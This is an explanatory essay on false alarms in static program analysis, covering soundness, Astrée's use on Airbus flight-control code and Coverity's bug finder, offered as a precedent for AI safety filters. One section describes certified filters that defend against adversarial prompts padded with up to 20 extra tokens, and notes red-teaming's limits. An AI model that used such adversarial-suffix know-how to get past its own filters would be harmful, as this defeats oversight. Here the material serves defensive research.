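# False alarms in static program analysis as a precedent for conservative AI safety filters

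## Why a checker that misses nothing raises false alarms

Static program analysis is the automatic examination of a program's code without running it. A static analyzer reports places where the code may go wrong, such as a division by zero or a read past the end of an array. Compilers have used the technique since the early 1960s to produce faster code, and programmers later adopted it to find errors. Engineers can design an analyzer that misses no error of the kind it looks for, but it will also raise false alarms, which are reports of errors that cannot occur. Software companies have decades of experience with how many false alarms programmers tolerate before they ignore a tool or switch it off. Companies that run large AI models now have a related problem with the filters they use to catch harmful requests and answers. Researchers have begun to attach mathematical proofs to some of these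 filters, but a filter that leans towards catching everything also stops people who meant no harm.

*Static Program Analysis* (Møller and Schwartzbach, 2025) uses a short C program to show the advantage of analysis over testing. The program contains several serious memory errors, all behind a condition that holds only when it starts with an argument count of exactly 42. A tester who never tries that number sees a program that works, and a standard compiler with its warnings switched on finds nothing. Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. An analyzer reasons about all inputs together, so it can in principle establish that bugs are absent.

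An analyzer is sound if it misses no violation of the property it checks, under its stated assumptions. An analyzer that is sound for division by zero may not detect a wrong formula. Bertrane, Cousot and colleagues explain in *Static Analysis and Verification of Aerospace Software by Abstract Interpretation* that a result about a C program holds only for the assumed integer sizes, memory layout and so on of the target machine. People who build automated testing tools use the word in the opposite sense, calling a tool sound if every error it reports is genuine, however many it misses. In verification, and in the comparison with AI filters, "sound" has the first meaning.

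### Why no checker is perfect

No checker can be sound, raise no false alarms and always finish for every program in an ordinary programming language. The general result, Rice's theorem of 1953, is informally that no algorithm can correctly answer any interesting question about the input and output behaviour of all programs. The proof for a particular question is short and rests on Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

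Møller and Schwartzbach show that no analyzer can always decide whether a variable keeps a constant value, and their argument carries over to division by zero. For any program P that contains no division, we can write a second program that runs P and then divides 1 by 0. The second program divides by zero if and only if P stops. A checker for division by zero that was always right and always finished could therefore decide whether any such P stops, which Turing showed is impossible. Their textbook also proves that no analyzer can always decide whether a program may fail, even when every program it examines is certain to halt.

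Giving up any one of the three wishes makes the other two easy to satisfy. A tool that reports every line as a bug misses nothing, and a tool that declares every line free of bugs never raises a false alarm. The Dr. Dobb's article *Detecting Bugs in Safety-Critical Code* points out that neither is useful. A tool could avoid both kinds of mistake by running the program on one input after another, a few steps of each at a time, and reporting every division by zero it met, but on a correct program with unlimited inputs it would never finish. Designers of sound analyzers keep soundness and termination and accept that the tool will be inconclusive on infinitely many programs. It will also succeed on infinitely many, and Bertrane and colleagues describe the designer's art as making it succeed on the ones its users care about. The theorem therefore makes false alarms unavoidable in general, but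 it sets no minimum for any particular program, which may well have none.

### Over-approximation in one division

Sound analyzers finish in finite time by over-approximating the program's behaviour, which means they work with a description that includes everything the program can do and some things it cannot. Suppose x is between −2 and 2, and the program divides by x*x + 1. Trying every value of x may be impossible, so a simple analyzer calculates with only the two ends of the range, [−2, 2].

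To multiply two ranges, the analyzer multiplies their ends in every combination and keeps the smallest and largest results. −2 times −2 is 4, −2 times 2 is −4, and 2 times 2 is 4, so the range for x*x is [−4, 4]. Adding 1 gives [−3, 5]. That range includes zero, so the analyzer raises an alarm.

The alarm is false. A square is never negative, so x*x lies between 0 and 4 and the divisor between 1 and 5. The multiplication rule treats its two factors as unrelated, so it allows for −2 times 2, even though x cannot be both at once. The range [−3, 5] is therefore too wide, but it contains every value the divisor can take. If it had left out zero, the division would have been certain to be safe.

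Splitting the range of x in two removes the false alarm. If x lies between −2 and 0, the products of the ends are 4 and 0, so x*x lies in [0, 4] and the divisor in [1, 5]. If x lies between 0 and 2, the result is the same. The divisor is never zero in either case, so the analyzer raises no alarm and has proved that the division cannot fail. Bertrane and colleagues call this partitioning and describe a related use. When a program divides by x itself, and x can be anything except zero, a single range covering all those values would also include zero, so the analyzer has to keep the negative and positive values separate.

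Some false alarms take more splitting to remove. If the divisor is x*x − x + 1, its true minimum is 3/4, but for x between 0 and 2 the simple rules give a lower bound of 0 − 2 + 1, or −1, so the alarm remains after the split by sign. Cutting the stretch from 0 to 2 in half raises the lower bound only to 0, which still triggers the alarm, but cutting it into quarters removes it. Greater precision takes more computation, and the number of cases multiplies with each variable, so ten variables with two cases each already make 1,024 combinations. An analyzer for real programs therefore has to split selectively, using rules of thumb about where a split is likely to help.

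Some false alarms occur because the analyzer lacks information about something outside the code, and more precise arithmetic will not remove them. Without information about a voltage sensor, for example, an analyzer must allow for any number the hardware register can hold. If the real voltage stays within a narrower range, an engineer can specify that range and the alarm may go away, but the proof then also depends on the assumption that the range is correct.

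### Sound analyzers and bug finders

The other way to cut false alarms is to give up soundness. Static analyzers that do this are called bug finders, and one example is the commercial tool that Bessey, Block and colleagues built at the company Coverity. For the division above, a bug finder might raise an alarm only if it found a value of x that makes the divisor zero. It would correctly report nothing for x*x + 1, but it would also miss a real division by zero if its search ended too early.

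Smaragdakis, a computer scientist at the University of Athens, distinguishes bug detectors from verifiers by how one should read their warnings. A bug detector's list amounts to a claim that these are real bugs, while a verifier's amounts to a claim that there are no others. In practice, nearly all serious bug detectors report some false alarms as well as missing some bugs. Their warnings are still worth reading, but users learn little from an empty list. Users of a sound verifier want an empty list, because it proves that the program is free of the kind of error the verifier checks for.

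Tools that are sound without exceptions are rare. *In Defense of Soundiness*, a manifesto by researchers in the field published in Communications of the ACM, reports that its signatories knew of no realistic whole-program analyzer that avoided deliberately unsound choices. For example, JavaScript's eval command runs text as code, so a sound analyzer would have to assume that eval might do anything, and the result would be too vague to use. Most tools therefore treat eval as doing nothing unless they can work out the text in advance. The exceptions tend to be tools that restrict the programs they accept. Astrée, an analyzer for control software in aircraft and similar systems, accepts only C code without dynamic memory allocation or recursion, according to École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*.

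Whether a tool should be sound depends on where it will be used. In *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*, Xie, Naik and colleagues weigh three things against each other: the errors that an unsound tool misses, the computing time, and the time users spend on the tool, much of which may go on false alarms. They expected sound tools to catch on where soundness adds almost no burden, or where a single missed bug could be catastrophic. Adoption has roughly followed that pattern. In *Sound Static Program Analysis in Modern Software Engineering*, the report of a research seminar in October 2025, Ferrara, Hadarean and colleagues call sound analysis indispensable in safety-critical embedded systems, the software inside machines such as aircraft. They describe limited uptake in desktop and web applications, where many companies rely on shallower checks. The seminar's organisers wanted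 to see more sound analysis in industry, so they had little reason to understate its reach.

### Certified AI filters

An AI safety filter is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. It screens what goes into a model or comes out of it, and blocks, escalates or reroutes whatever it classes as harmful. Most filters come with no proof, and their developers rely on red-teaming, in which people or programs attack the filter. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) observes that this shows only that the attacks tried have failed, which is the same point Dijkstra made about testing. A certified filter comes with a proof that its verdict on a harmful input will stay the same under every change in a defined set, such as adding up to 20 tokens (words or fragments of words) to the end of a request. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal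 and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first such filter for requests to language models. It flags a request if an ordinary filter flags the request or any of a set of shortened versions of it.

A certified filter resembles the sound analyzer in that it checks requests the user never wrote, much as the analyzer allows for values the divisor never takes. Both raise a flag if they find a single bad case, so enlarging the set of cases can add flags but never remove any. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) gives "How can I not bomb the test at school?" as an example of a harmless request that crude filters wrongly class as unsafe. A certified filter that erases words from the end would also have to check "How can I not bomb", which lacks the words that made the question innocent.

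Kumar and colleagues do not prove a guarantee for harmless requests. They argue that nobody will try to make their own harmless request look dangerous, so they measure accuracy on these requests instead. With the language model Llama 2 as the underlying filter and up to 20 tokens erased from the end, their method labelled 97% of harmless requests correctly.

But the likeness is limited, because harm lacks the exact definition that division by zero has. The certificate is a guarantee against tampering, and it covers only harmful requests that the underlying filter already recognises. In the Llama 2 version, the filter recognised 92% of the harmful requests in the test set.

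### Two rates with one name

"False positive rate" usually refers to different fractions in static analysis and in AI filtering, which makes the two fields' records harder to compare. The counts below are invented and describe a checker that misses nothing. For an analyzer, "harmful" means a real error and "harmless" means a safe operation.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 0 | 100 |
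| Harmless | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |
| Total | 400 | 9,700 | 10,100 |

The false-alarm share is the fraction of reports that are false, here 300 out of 400, or 75%. Papers on static analysis mostly give this figure. The false-block rate is the fraction of harmless inputs that the checker flags, here 300 out of 10,000, or 3%. Papers on machine learning give this rate instead.

Both percentages have counterparts in published work. Kumar and colleagues' figure of 97% implies a false-block rate of 3%. Dr. Dobb's reports that users of static analyzers often accept a "false-positive rate" of 75 to 90% for serious flaws such as buffer overruns, but usually find more than 50% unacceptable for less risky ones. The article presents these numbers as practical experience, without data. They make sense only as shares of the reports a programmer has to read. In the table, 3% and 75% describe the same checker,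 so comparing the two published figures directly would wrongly suggest that the AI filter is far more accurate than the static analyzers.

The false-alarm share also depends on how common harm is, so neither figure can be worked out from the other by a simple correction. If the harmless row stayed the same but there were only 10 harmful items, all flagged, the false-alarm share would rise to 300 out of 310, about 97%. With 1,000 harmful items, all flagged, it would fall to about 23%. The false-block rate would be 3% in both cases. The false-alarm share matters more to a programmer working through a list of warnings or an employee reviewing flagged conversations, while the false-block rate matters more to someone who sends a chatbot an innocent question.

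Some of the literature on sound analyzers uses a third denominator, the number of operations in the program. École Normale Supérieure puts the typical figure for general-purpose analyzers at 10 to 20% by this measure. Since most operations in a working program are safe, this is much closer to a false-block rate than to a false-alarm share, and it can make a tool look better than it feels to use. At 1%, a program with 100,000 operations produces 1,000 false alarms. If it also contained ten real errors, a programmer would read a hundred false alarms for each real error.

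## Astrée at Airbus: reducing false alarms to zero

Airbus engineers held that a static analyzer for flight-control software should eventually raise no false alarms. They met that goal with Astrée, which École Normale Supérieure in Paris began developing in November 2001. Mauborgne explains in *ASTRÉE* that critical programs had outgrown the older methods of checking them, and that testing could take hundreds of person-years without being fully satisfactory. The team designed the tool for a single user and one kind of program.

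### One family of programs

The programs are synchronous: a clock fixes when each piece of code runs. After initialization, each program repeats one loop for the whole flight. It reads its inputs, computes commands for the aircraft, writes them out and waits for the next clock tick, perhaps a hundredth of a second later. Engineers specify most of each program as diagrams, and a code generator turns them into C.

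*A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, 2003) describes work on one such program, with 132,000 lines and about 10,000 global variables. The code's restricted use of C made some of the analysis easy, but the variables depended on one another so closely that ignoring any part of the program caused false alarms. The researchers could not ask for changes to make the code easier to analyze. A commercial analyzer based on the same theory had already failed on this software. According to slides by Blanchet and colleagues, it needed too much time and memory and raised very many false alarms.

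Rice's theorem concerns all programs, so it did not rule out a better result for particular ones. Blanchet and colleagues note that for any finite set of programs, some way of describing their behaviour gives full precision. To find one, they started with a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, such as a division by zero or an overflow (a result too large for the computer's number format). They could therefore treat every alarm as false, at least in principle. They repeatedly traced a few alarms to their cause, changed the analyzer and ran it again. One change typically removed dozens or even hundreds of alarms, because an imprecise value early in a program causes further alarms wherever later code uses it.

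Most of the changes involved abstract domains, the components of an analyzer that each track one kind of fact about the variables. According to the slides, tracking ranges alone produced thousands of false alarms. Blanchet and colleagues started from a version that also had a domain for the clock, and it raised 1,200 false alarms on the main program. Further domains and other refinements cut this to 11, and to 3 on some versions of the program. The researchers do not break down the reduction by domain, though they mention that an early form of the Boolean domain removed dozens of false alarms.

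### Clocks, Booleans and filters

Flight-control code contains many counters, such as one that records how many ticks in a row a signal has been on. An analyzer that tracks only ranges finds that the counter can rise by one on every pass of an endless loop, so it warns of an overflow. The clock domain adds a hidden variable that counts ticks, and tracks the difference between that variable and the counter. The counter starts at zero and rises by at most one per tick, so it can never exceed the number of ticks. In one Astrée analysis, the Airbus engineers Delmas and Souyris set the maximum number of ticks at 3,600,000, or ten hours at a hundredth of a second each. A signed 32-bit integer can hold more than two billion, so the counter can't overflow and the alarm goes away.

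The second difficulty comes from Boolean variables. Where a person would write a single test, the code generator often stores the test's result in a Boolean and uses it much later. A short example from École Normale Supérieure sets B to true if X is zero, and later divides by X only if B is false. The division is safe, but an analyzer that keeps separate ranges for B and X does not record that X is nonzero whenever B is false. The Boolean tree domain stores one range of X for when B is true and another for when B is false.

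The program had about 4,000 Booleans, and each additional Boolean can double the number of cases to analyze. Blanchet and colleagues therefore grouped together only variables that affected each other. A looser grouping rule removed more false alarms but produced groups of up to 36 Booleans, which made the analysis far too slow. With a limit of three Booleans per group, the analysis was both fast and precise enough.

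Astrée needed a separate domain for digital filters that smooth a signal by computing each output from the previous two and a term t for the inputs. Suppose the new output is 1.5 times the last one, minus 0.7 times the one before, plus t, and t stays between −1 and 1. If the two earlier outputs lie between −10 and 10, calculating with ranges allows a new output as high as 15 + 7 + 1 = 23. The next step allows 42.5, and the range keeps growing until the analyzer warns of an overflow. The real output stays small because subtracting the older value limits its growth.

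The filter domain follows two successive outputs together. Write X for the last output and Y for the one before, so that the new output is aX − bY + t, and let T be the largest size that t can have. For b between 0 and 1 and a² less than 4b, Blanchet and colleagues consider the condition

X² − aXY + bY² ≤ k.

The pairs (X, Y) that satisfy the condition fill an ellipse. If the condition holds before a step, its left side is at most (√(bk) + T)² after the step. This is at most k when √k is at least T/(1 − √b), so a pair that starts inside a large enough ellipse never leaves it. In the example, k can be about 37.5, which keeps every output between roughly −13.8 and 13.8. Astrée uses a slightly larger bound to allow for rounding errors.

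A user could not have removed these alarms by telling the analyzer the correct range. *The ASTRÉE Analyzer* (Cousot, Cousot et al.) points out that an analysis based on ranges cannot use the correct bounds, because one more step of the calculation leads outside them again. Somebody had to recognise the filter, work out the mathematics and build it into the tool.

### From 467 alarms to none

Souyris and Delmas (2007), in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, report that Airbus ran the specialised tool on a control program of about 200,000 lines, with over 10,000 global variables. Each run took about six hours, and the first produced 467 alarms.

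Delmas and Souyris traced some of the false alarms to a short routine called SYNC. For one use of the routine, Astrée calculated that the input lay between about −5,000 and 6,700 and the output between −1,000,000 and 1,400,000, a range about 200 times wider. A later use of SYNC depended on that output, and Astrée calculated that its result could be any number the format can hold. The engineers found no setting that would help, so they extracted a small example and took it to Astrée's developers.

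The cause was widening, a shortcut that lets the analysis of a loop finish. The analyzer enlarges a variable's range in a few big jumps instead of following it pass by pass. It was jumping too often for SYNC, so the developers delivered a new version with an option to jump less often. All the SYNC alarms disappeared and 327 alarms remained. Souyris and Delmas describe this step as tuning the options, although it depended on an option that was added after the engineers began.

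Many of the remaining alarms pointed to the function G_P, which estimates values between the entries of a table. Its last instruction divides by the difference between two neighbouring entries. In the table the engineers examined, each entry exceeded the one before it by more than 1, so the divisor could not be zero.

An invented table with the entries 0, 10, 25 and 45 shows why Astrée nevertheless raised an alarm. The lower of two neighbouring entries can be any of the first three, so it lies between 0 and 25. The upper one lies between 10 and 45. Subtracting the first range from the second gives −15 to 45, which includes zero. As with x*x in the earlier division example, the analyzer treated two related quantities as independent. If it considers each position in the table separately, the differences are 10, 15 and 20, and the alarm disappears.

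The engineers requested this case-by-case analysis by adding one directive before the calculation and one after it. This eliminated the alarms inside G_P and many in code that used its results, reducing the total from 327 to 11.

These two repairs removed 456 of the original 467 alarms. Making a sound analyzer more precise cannot make it miss a real error, so at least about 98% of the original alarms were false. That exceeds the 75 to 90% that Dr. Dobb's describes as often acceptable for serious flaws. The engineers could work with such a list because most of the alarms had a few common causes, so they did not have to investigate each one separately.

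Some of the last 11 alarms were true. One concerned an instruction that adds two constants, written in hexadecimal, and stores the sum as a signed 32-bit integer:

MODULE_NUMBER = 0x80000000 + 0x38343031;

The first constant is 2,147,483,648, one more than the largest number a signed 32-bit integer can hold. The C standard therefore treats it as unsigned, and the sum, 3,090,427,953, is also too large for the variable. Most compilers handle the conversion, but the standard lets each compiler determine the result. Souyris and Delmas suggest writing the first constant as (−2147483647 − 1), which is probably what the programmer meant.

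Another alarm warned about a division by the sum of two hardware readings. The code checks that neither reading is below 25 but then reads the hardware again for the division, by which time the values may have changed. Delmas and Souyris call this alarm obviously not false. A later article, *Astrée* (Kästner, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2010), by the tool's developers and the company that now sells it, describes all 467 alarms as false, which cannot be right.

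The engineers eventually reduced the number of false alarms to zero. Souyris and Delmas attribute the work to a "non-expert user from industry", but add that such a user has to understand the principles behind the tool.

### Why Airbus wanted zero

Astrée gives the location of a possible error and the ranges involved, but an engineer has to find out whether the error can really happen. The engineer works backwards from the suspicious operation to find where a range becomes wider than it should be. *Understanding the Origin of Alarms in ASTRÉE* (Rival, 2005) reports that even simple alarms may take days to classify. Blanchet and colleagues estimated that a false-alarm rate of 5% in a program of a few hundred thousand lines would require several person-years of this work. Mauborgne considered the effort far too great even if only 1% of lines had alarms. An engineer may also wrongly dismiss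 an alarm, leaving a real error in a program that everyone believes has none.

The engineers could not skip the alarms that looked unlikely, because one true alarm can hide others. After raising an alarm for an error such as a division by zero, Astrée continues analyzing only the executions in which the error did not occur. If X lies between 0 and 10 and the program computes 1/X twice in a row, Astrée reports only the first division, because X cannot be zero in any execution that gets past it.

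Delmas and Souyris give a more dangerous example. A program sets x to 1, writes a zero into position i of an array with four elements, and then computes 1/x. If i can be as large as 10, Astrée warns about the write but sets aside the executions in which it is out of bounds, so it does not warn about the division. In those executions, the write may overwrite x with zero, and the division then fails without an alarm. If the alarm about the write had been false, those executions could never happen, and no division error would have been missed. An engineer has to investigate the alarm to know which case applies.

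Souyris and Delmas accept that the proof is complete once people have shown every alarm to be false, but they call zero false alarms mandatory "for industrial reasons". This requirement comes from the cost and unreliability of manual checking, and from the aim of proving that no errors remain. Companies that only wanted to find errors could be less strict. Kästner and colleagues report that users of less precise analyzers often fixed only the definite errors because there were too many possible ones to inspect.

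### The A340, the A380 and the edge of the family

In November 2003 Astrée proved, with no false alarms, that the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340 was free of run-time errors, the only errors Astrée's proofs cover. According to École Normale Supérieure, the program had 132,000 lines and the analysis took 80 minutes on an ordinary PC. The developers then extended the tool for the A380, and Airbus was using it on that aircraft's flight-control code by the end of 2004, a few months before the A380's first flight. Cousot and colleagues list three programs with no false alarms, the largest of which had 400,000 lines and took nearly 12 hours to analyze. *Towards an Industrial Use of Sound Static Analysis* (Miné and Delmas, 2015) reports that by 2015 Airbus was using Astrée on control programs of up to 650,000 lines.

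The results also depended on continuing help from the developers. Delmas and Souyris tried Astrée on an avionics program at the edge of the family, which converts data from one format to another and does little arithmetic. Astrée raised few false alarms, but one of them shows how quickly a user can run out of options. The program looks up a starting position and a number of entries in one table, then reads that many entries from a second table. The highest starting position, 1,117, and the highest number of entries, 342, were in different rows. Astrée combined them and reported that the program might read as far as position 1,458, well past the useful data.

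The engineers asked for a case-by-case analysis of the rows, as they had done for G_P. Astrée then found the right limit on the sum of the two numbers, but the alarm remained. It disappeared only after the developers improved the exchange of information between the range domain and the octagon domain, which tracks sums and differences of pairs of variables.

Delmas and Souyris concluded that such a tool needs a one-to-one relationship between customer and supplier. The customer must reveal how its programs work and provide examples, and the supplier must be ready to change the analyzer whenever the user's settings are no longer enough. They warned that any change to a program could make the analysis too imprecise again. Kästner and colleagues are more optimistic and say users rarely have to change their settings as a program develops. Both may be true of Airbus's control software, where new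 code tends to resemble the old.

### Concurrent software and AstréeA

Astrée was not sound for asynchronous programs, in which several threads (separate sequences of instructions) share memory and can interrupt one another. Airbus uses such programs for cockpit displays and other functions less critical than flight control. In 2005 Cousot and colleagues expected that analysing them would require completely redesigning how Astrée handled memory and loops. AstréeA, the tool eventually built for these programs, was an extension that reused much of the original.

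The threads can interleave in too many ways for an analyzer to try them all. AstréeA first analyses each thread alone and records which values it may write to shared variables. It then analyses every thread again, taking the other threads' writes into account, and repeats this until it finds no new values. The method is sound, but the first version recorded only a range for each variable and thread, which was often too imprecise. In one program, a thread measures elapsed time by subtracting an old clock reading from a new one. Other threads only move the clock forward, but a range does not record the order of the readings, so the analyzer had to assume that the new reading could be earlier than the old one. The developers added a domain that records which variables can only increase.

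Miné and Delmas report that early experiments on the main test program, which has 15 threads and 2.1 million lines, gave more than 12,000 alarms. Specialisation reduced the number to 1,095 but required 2,302 directives in the code, compared with two for G_P. In *AstréeA*, Miné acknowledged that the results were "not yet as impressive as those of Astrée".

For this less critical software, Miné and Delmas considered it acceptable to aim for one alarm per 500 handwritten lines and one per 10,000 generated lines, rather than zero. They describe this goal as almost reached. The table applies it to the programs they describe in enough detail. The second program does a similar job for a different aircraft, and Airbus engineers analysed two versions of it.

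| Program | Hand-written lines | Generated lines | Alarms the goal allows | Alarms raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test program | 100,000 | 2 million | 400 | 1,095 |
| Second program, earlier version | 155,000 | about 1.7 million | about 480 | 8,573 |
| Second program, later version | 160,000 | about 1.9 million | about 510 | 10,735 |

The main program had nearly three times the permitted number of alarms, so "almost reached" is a generous description even of that result. The two versions of the second program had about 18 and 21 times the permitted number, although more than 99.5% of their lines had no alarm. The second program had benefited from the work on the first, but the developers had put less effort into adapting AstréeA to its code.

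In a 32,000-line part of a maintenance program, AstréeA still raised 865 alarms after refinement. Threads were part of the difficulty, but most of the alarms came from complicated handling of text and memory addresses. Flight-control code does little of either, so Astrée's developers had never needed to model such operations precisely.

To use such an analysis for certification, a company must show by other means, such as code review, that each remaining alarm is false. If each of the main program's 1,095 alarms took a working day to check, one engineer would need about five years to check them all.

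## Coverity: giving up soundness to keep users' trust

Airbus engineers had to account for every alarm before they could rely on Astrée's proof, but Coverity's customers could stop reading the reports. The company turned a Stanford University research tool into a commercial bug finder in 2002. By December 2009, about 700 customers, with more than a billion lines of code between them, had licensed it.

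*A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey, Block and colleagues, 2010) describes how Coverity won these customers. A salesperson and an engineer visited a company, ran the tool in the morning on code they had never seen, and presented the results the same afternoon. The code could run to 20 or 30 million lines, which left no time to pick out the good reports. Companies that bought the tool mostly ran it every night, and their programmers labelled each report as a true error or a false alarm.

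### Why Coverity chose an unsound tool

Coverity wanted to find as many serious errors as possible in millions of lines of code, with few false alarms and little setup. Unlike a sound analyzer, its tool could ignore any code that caused too many false alarms or made the analysis too complicated, and in extreme cases it skipped entire files. In *System-specific static bug finding*, slides from the company's early years, Engler, Chou and colleagues also argued that the first, simple analysis finds most of the bugs of a given kind, so it is better to move on to another kind than to hunt for the last few.

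One of their checks concerns pointers, variables that hold memory addresses. A null pointer doesn't point to anything, and a program that follows one usually crashes. A sound analyzer would have to prove that no pointer is null when the program follows it. Engler and colleagues looked for contradictions instead. A programmer who follows a pointer presumably believes that it isn't null. If the same programmer then tests whether it is null, they presumably believe that it might be. One belief must be wrong, and the tool can report the conflict without working out which.

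This check found 102 bugs and raised only 4 false alarms, but it misses any null pointer that nobody tested. Other checks in the slides were less accurate. One looked for programs that follow a pointer after finding it null. It caught 79 errors and raised 26 false alarms (25% of its reports). Another looked for programs that use memory after releasing it, and it caught 23 errors and raised 11 false alarms (32%). A security check raised about one false alarm for each real bug.

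Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library that became public in April 2014, showed what an unsound tool can miss. It let attackers read a server's memory, and the computer scientist John Regehr pointed out that Coverity had not found it. OpenSSL used an unchecked number from an incoming message to decide how much memory to copy. An analyzer can catch this by marking outside data as untrusted and following it through the program. However, Black Duck's *Detecting Heartbleed with Static Analysis*, an account from Coverity's side, describes the data's path through the code as so convoluted that the engineers had trouble following it by hand.

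Coverity's engineers then noticed that OpenSSL rearranged the bytes of the number, as programs often do with numbers that arrive over a network, so they decided to treat any number rearranged this way as untrusted. *Heartbleed and static analysis* (Lippert, 2014) explains that they needed a rule of thumb to keep the analysis fast and the false alarms few. The rule was sensible, but they thought of it only after the bug was public.

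### The loop of distrust

In Coverity's experience, problems easily arose when more than 30% of reports were false alarms. The company aimed for less than 20% in its "stable" checkers (a checker is the part of the tool that looks for one kind of error). When it had to choose between finding more bugs and raising fewer false alarms, it usually chose fewer false alarms.

Bessey and colleagues describe a feedback loop. When programmers investigate several reports and find that they are false, they trust the tool less and have less patience for the next report. If that report describes a real but complicated bug, they may misunderstand it and label it false. This seems to confirm that the tool is unreliable, so they trust it even less and are less likely to give the next complicated report a fair reading.

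Real bugs can stay in the code as a result. In a July 2009 online discussion of a Linux kernel flaw, one commenter wrote that Coverity had reported the flaw months earlier and nobody had fixed it. msmeissn (2009), in *Fun with NULL pointers, part 2*, guessed that the check for contradictory beliefs about pointers had caught it, and added that somebody still had to read and investigate all the reports. These are only forum comments, and the explanation they give is the number of reports rather than distrust.

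Coverity's founders at first expected better technology to eliminate false alarms. They changed their minds because they had seen the loop start with true reports that users did not understand. Suppose a tool produces 100 reports, of which 15 are false, and programmers misunderstand 20 of the 85 true ones. The tool meets the 20% target, but its users label 35% of the reports false. Even if the company removed all 15 false alarms, users would still reject 20 of the remaining 85 reports, or about 24%. (These numbers are invented.)

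More powerful analysis can make the problem worse. To confirm a report, a programmer has to repeat the tool's reasoning by hand, and a bug that takes ten steps to find also takes about ten steps to explain. Each step is another chance for the tool to make a mistake or for the programmer to get confused.

*Linux Kernel Developer Responses to Static Analysis Bug Reports* (Guo and Engler, 2009) provides some evidence for the loop from 2,125 Coverity reports on the Linux kernel. Engler co-founded Coverity, but the data show what 26 Linux developers did with the reports in their own time. After the first scan, in February 2006, the developers examined 72% of the reports from each of the two checkers with the highest shares of false alarms. In later scans, they examined only 37% of the reports from one and 41% from the other. Across all checkers, the share examined fell only from 63% to 59%.

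A similar but smaller difference appeared within individual files. If developers had marked a report in a file as a true bug, they examined 67% of the reports in the next scan of that file. If they had marked one as false, they examined 56%. If they had examined none, they examined 50% in the next scan, presumably because nobody was looking after those files.

The developers may have had other reasons to neglect the two checkers. Reports from one of them often required reading several functions, which is tedious even when the report is true. The seriousness of the error also mattered. Developers examined 79% of the reports about writes past the end of a fixed-size array, an error that can let an attacker into a system, even though that checker had one of the five highest false-alarm shares among the 12. The loop seems to be real, but Guo and Engler's figures do not suggest that it starts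 at any particular false-alarm share.

### What a single rate hides

Bessey and colleagues found that the first few reports mattered far more than the rest, so two tools with the same share of false alarms can make very different impressions. When roughly the first three reports were false, people tended to conclude that "This tool sucks". If 30% of reports are false and each is independent of the others, the chance that the first three are all false is only 2.7%. But one imprecise step in an analysis can cause many false alarms, as it did in Astrée, so a list may well begin with several. Engler and colleagues moved reports that needed a lot of analysis further down the list.

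Coverity particularly feared embarrassingly silly false alarms. An expensive tool usually needs a supporter inside the customer's company, and that person often has at least one enemy there who could turn such an alarm into a joke.

Users also rejected reports that were correct. In one trial, the tool reported a write just past the end of an array, and the programmer wrongly insisted that the C standard allowed it. After a heated argument, the programmer proposed that they "agree to disagree". Another programmer dismissed a report about a loop that could never run, saying that every loop runs at least once. Coverity's staff learned that arguing lost them sales, so they tried to bring as many of the customer's programmers as possible to the results meeting, hoping that a respected colleague would recognise the bug and explain it.

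Coverity dropped some analyses because users could not follow the results. For many years it did not report concurrency errors, in which threads interfere with each other, because they were hard to explain to many users, even though finding them was not especially difficult. But the company kept making its false-alarm suppression more sophisticated, since users did not have to understand reports they never saw. The false-alarm share does not count the real bugs that Coverity chose to leave out.

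Upgrades to the tool could also upset customers by changing the results. At one company, the tool had found about 2,400 errors, and programmers had fixed about 1,200 of them before the company upgraded. The new version reported 3,600. The manager was furious that the upgrade had apparently undone the team's work, and that the old version had missed so many errors. Customers also objected when an upgrade stopped reporting errors they already knew about, even if it found many new ones.

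Coverity therefore tried to keep changes in the results below 5% per release. This ruled out any technique that might change the results unpredictably, including randomised methods that would have made some very slow analyses practical. Even an improvement that removed false alarms could be unwelcome if it changed too much else.

### The evidence behind the 30%

Bessey and colleagues warn that they are drawing lessons from "a single data point", their own company. They don't say how many customers the 30% figure is based on, or how they measured the share of false alarms. A proper test would give similar teams versions of the tool with different shares of false alarms and see which teams stopped using it, but they don't report one.

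Much of Coverity's experience came from sales trials, in which customers judged an unfamiliar tool within a day or two and the presenters wanted to sell it. The trials are good evidence about first impressions, but weaker evidence about programmers who have used a tool for years and know which of its reports to take seriously.

Coverity's own measurements also show how much the share of false alarms depends on what one counts. Its *Open Source Report* (2008) gives an average of 13.32% across 250 open-source projects, or 3,853 false alarms among 28,916 reports. Coverity later announced 9.7% for 2012. In the 2008 data, a report counted as false only if a developer had marked it so. Just over 120 of the 250 projects had developers actively working on the reports, so unread reports lowered the share.

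Of the Linux reports that developers examined within a year, Guo and Engler found that 33% were labelled "true bug" and 17% "unsure". The only other label was "false positive", so about half must have received it, far more than the 13.32% figure suggests. Developers still examined 59% of the reports in later scans, so a share of false alarms well above 30% did not make them give up on the tool.

The 30% is a share of reports, so it cannot be used directly as a limit on an AI filter's false-block rate. For the hypothetical checker in the first section, with 100 real errors and 10,000 safe operations, 30% would mean about 43 false alarms, a false-block rate of only 0.4%.

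### Interviews with 20 developers

For *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013), Johnson, Song and colleagues interviewed 16 professionals at one large company and four graduate students who had worked in industry. In interviews of 40 to 60 minutes, the developers answered questions about their experience and suggested improvements. Most also thought aloud while using a tool, in many cases FindBugs, a free bug finder for Java.

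The researchers counted how many developers made a negative remark on each topic. Nineteen of the 20 complained that results were hard to understand, 17 that tools were hard to customise, and 15 that tools did not fit the way they worked. Fourteen criticised the tools' output, a category that included false alarms, the number of warnings and their layout. Some felt that false alarms would be less of a burden if the tools presented their results better.

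These interviews support Coverity's view that users have to understand a report before they will trust it. They cannot confirm or refute the 30% or 20% figures, because Johnson and colleagues did not measure what share of any tool's reports were false alarms. Their counts show how common each complaint was, which may differ from how often it made someone stop using a tool. Only four of the developers listed Coverity among the tools they had used.

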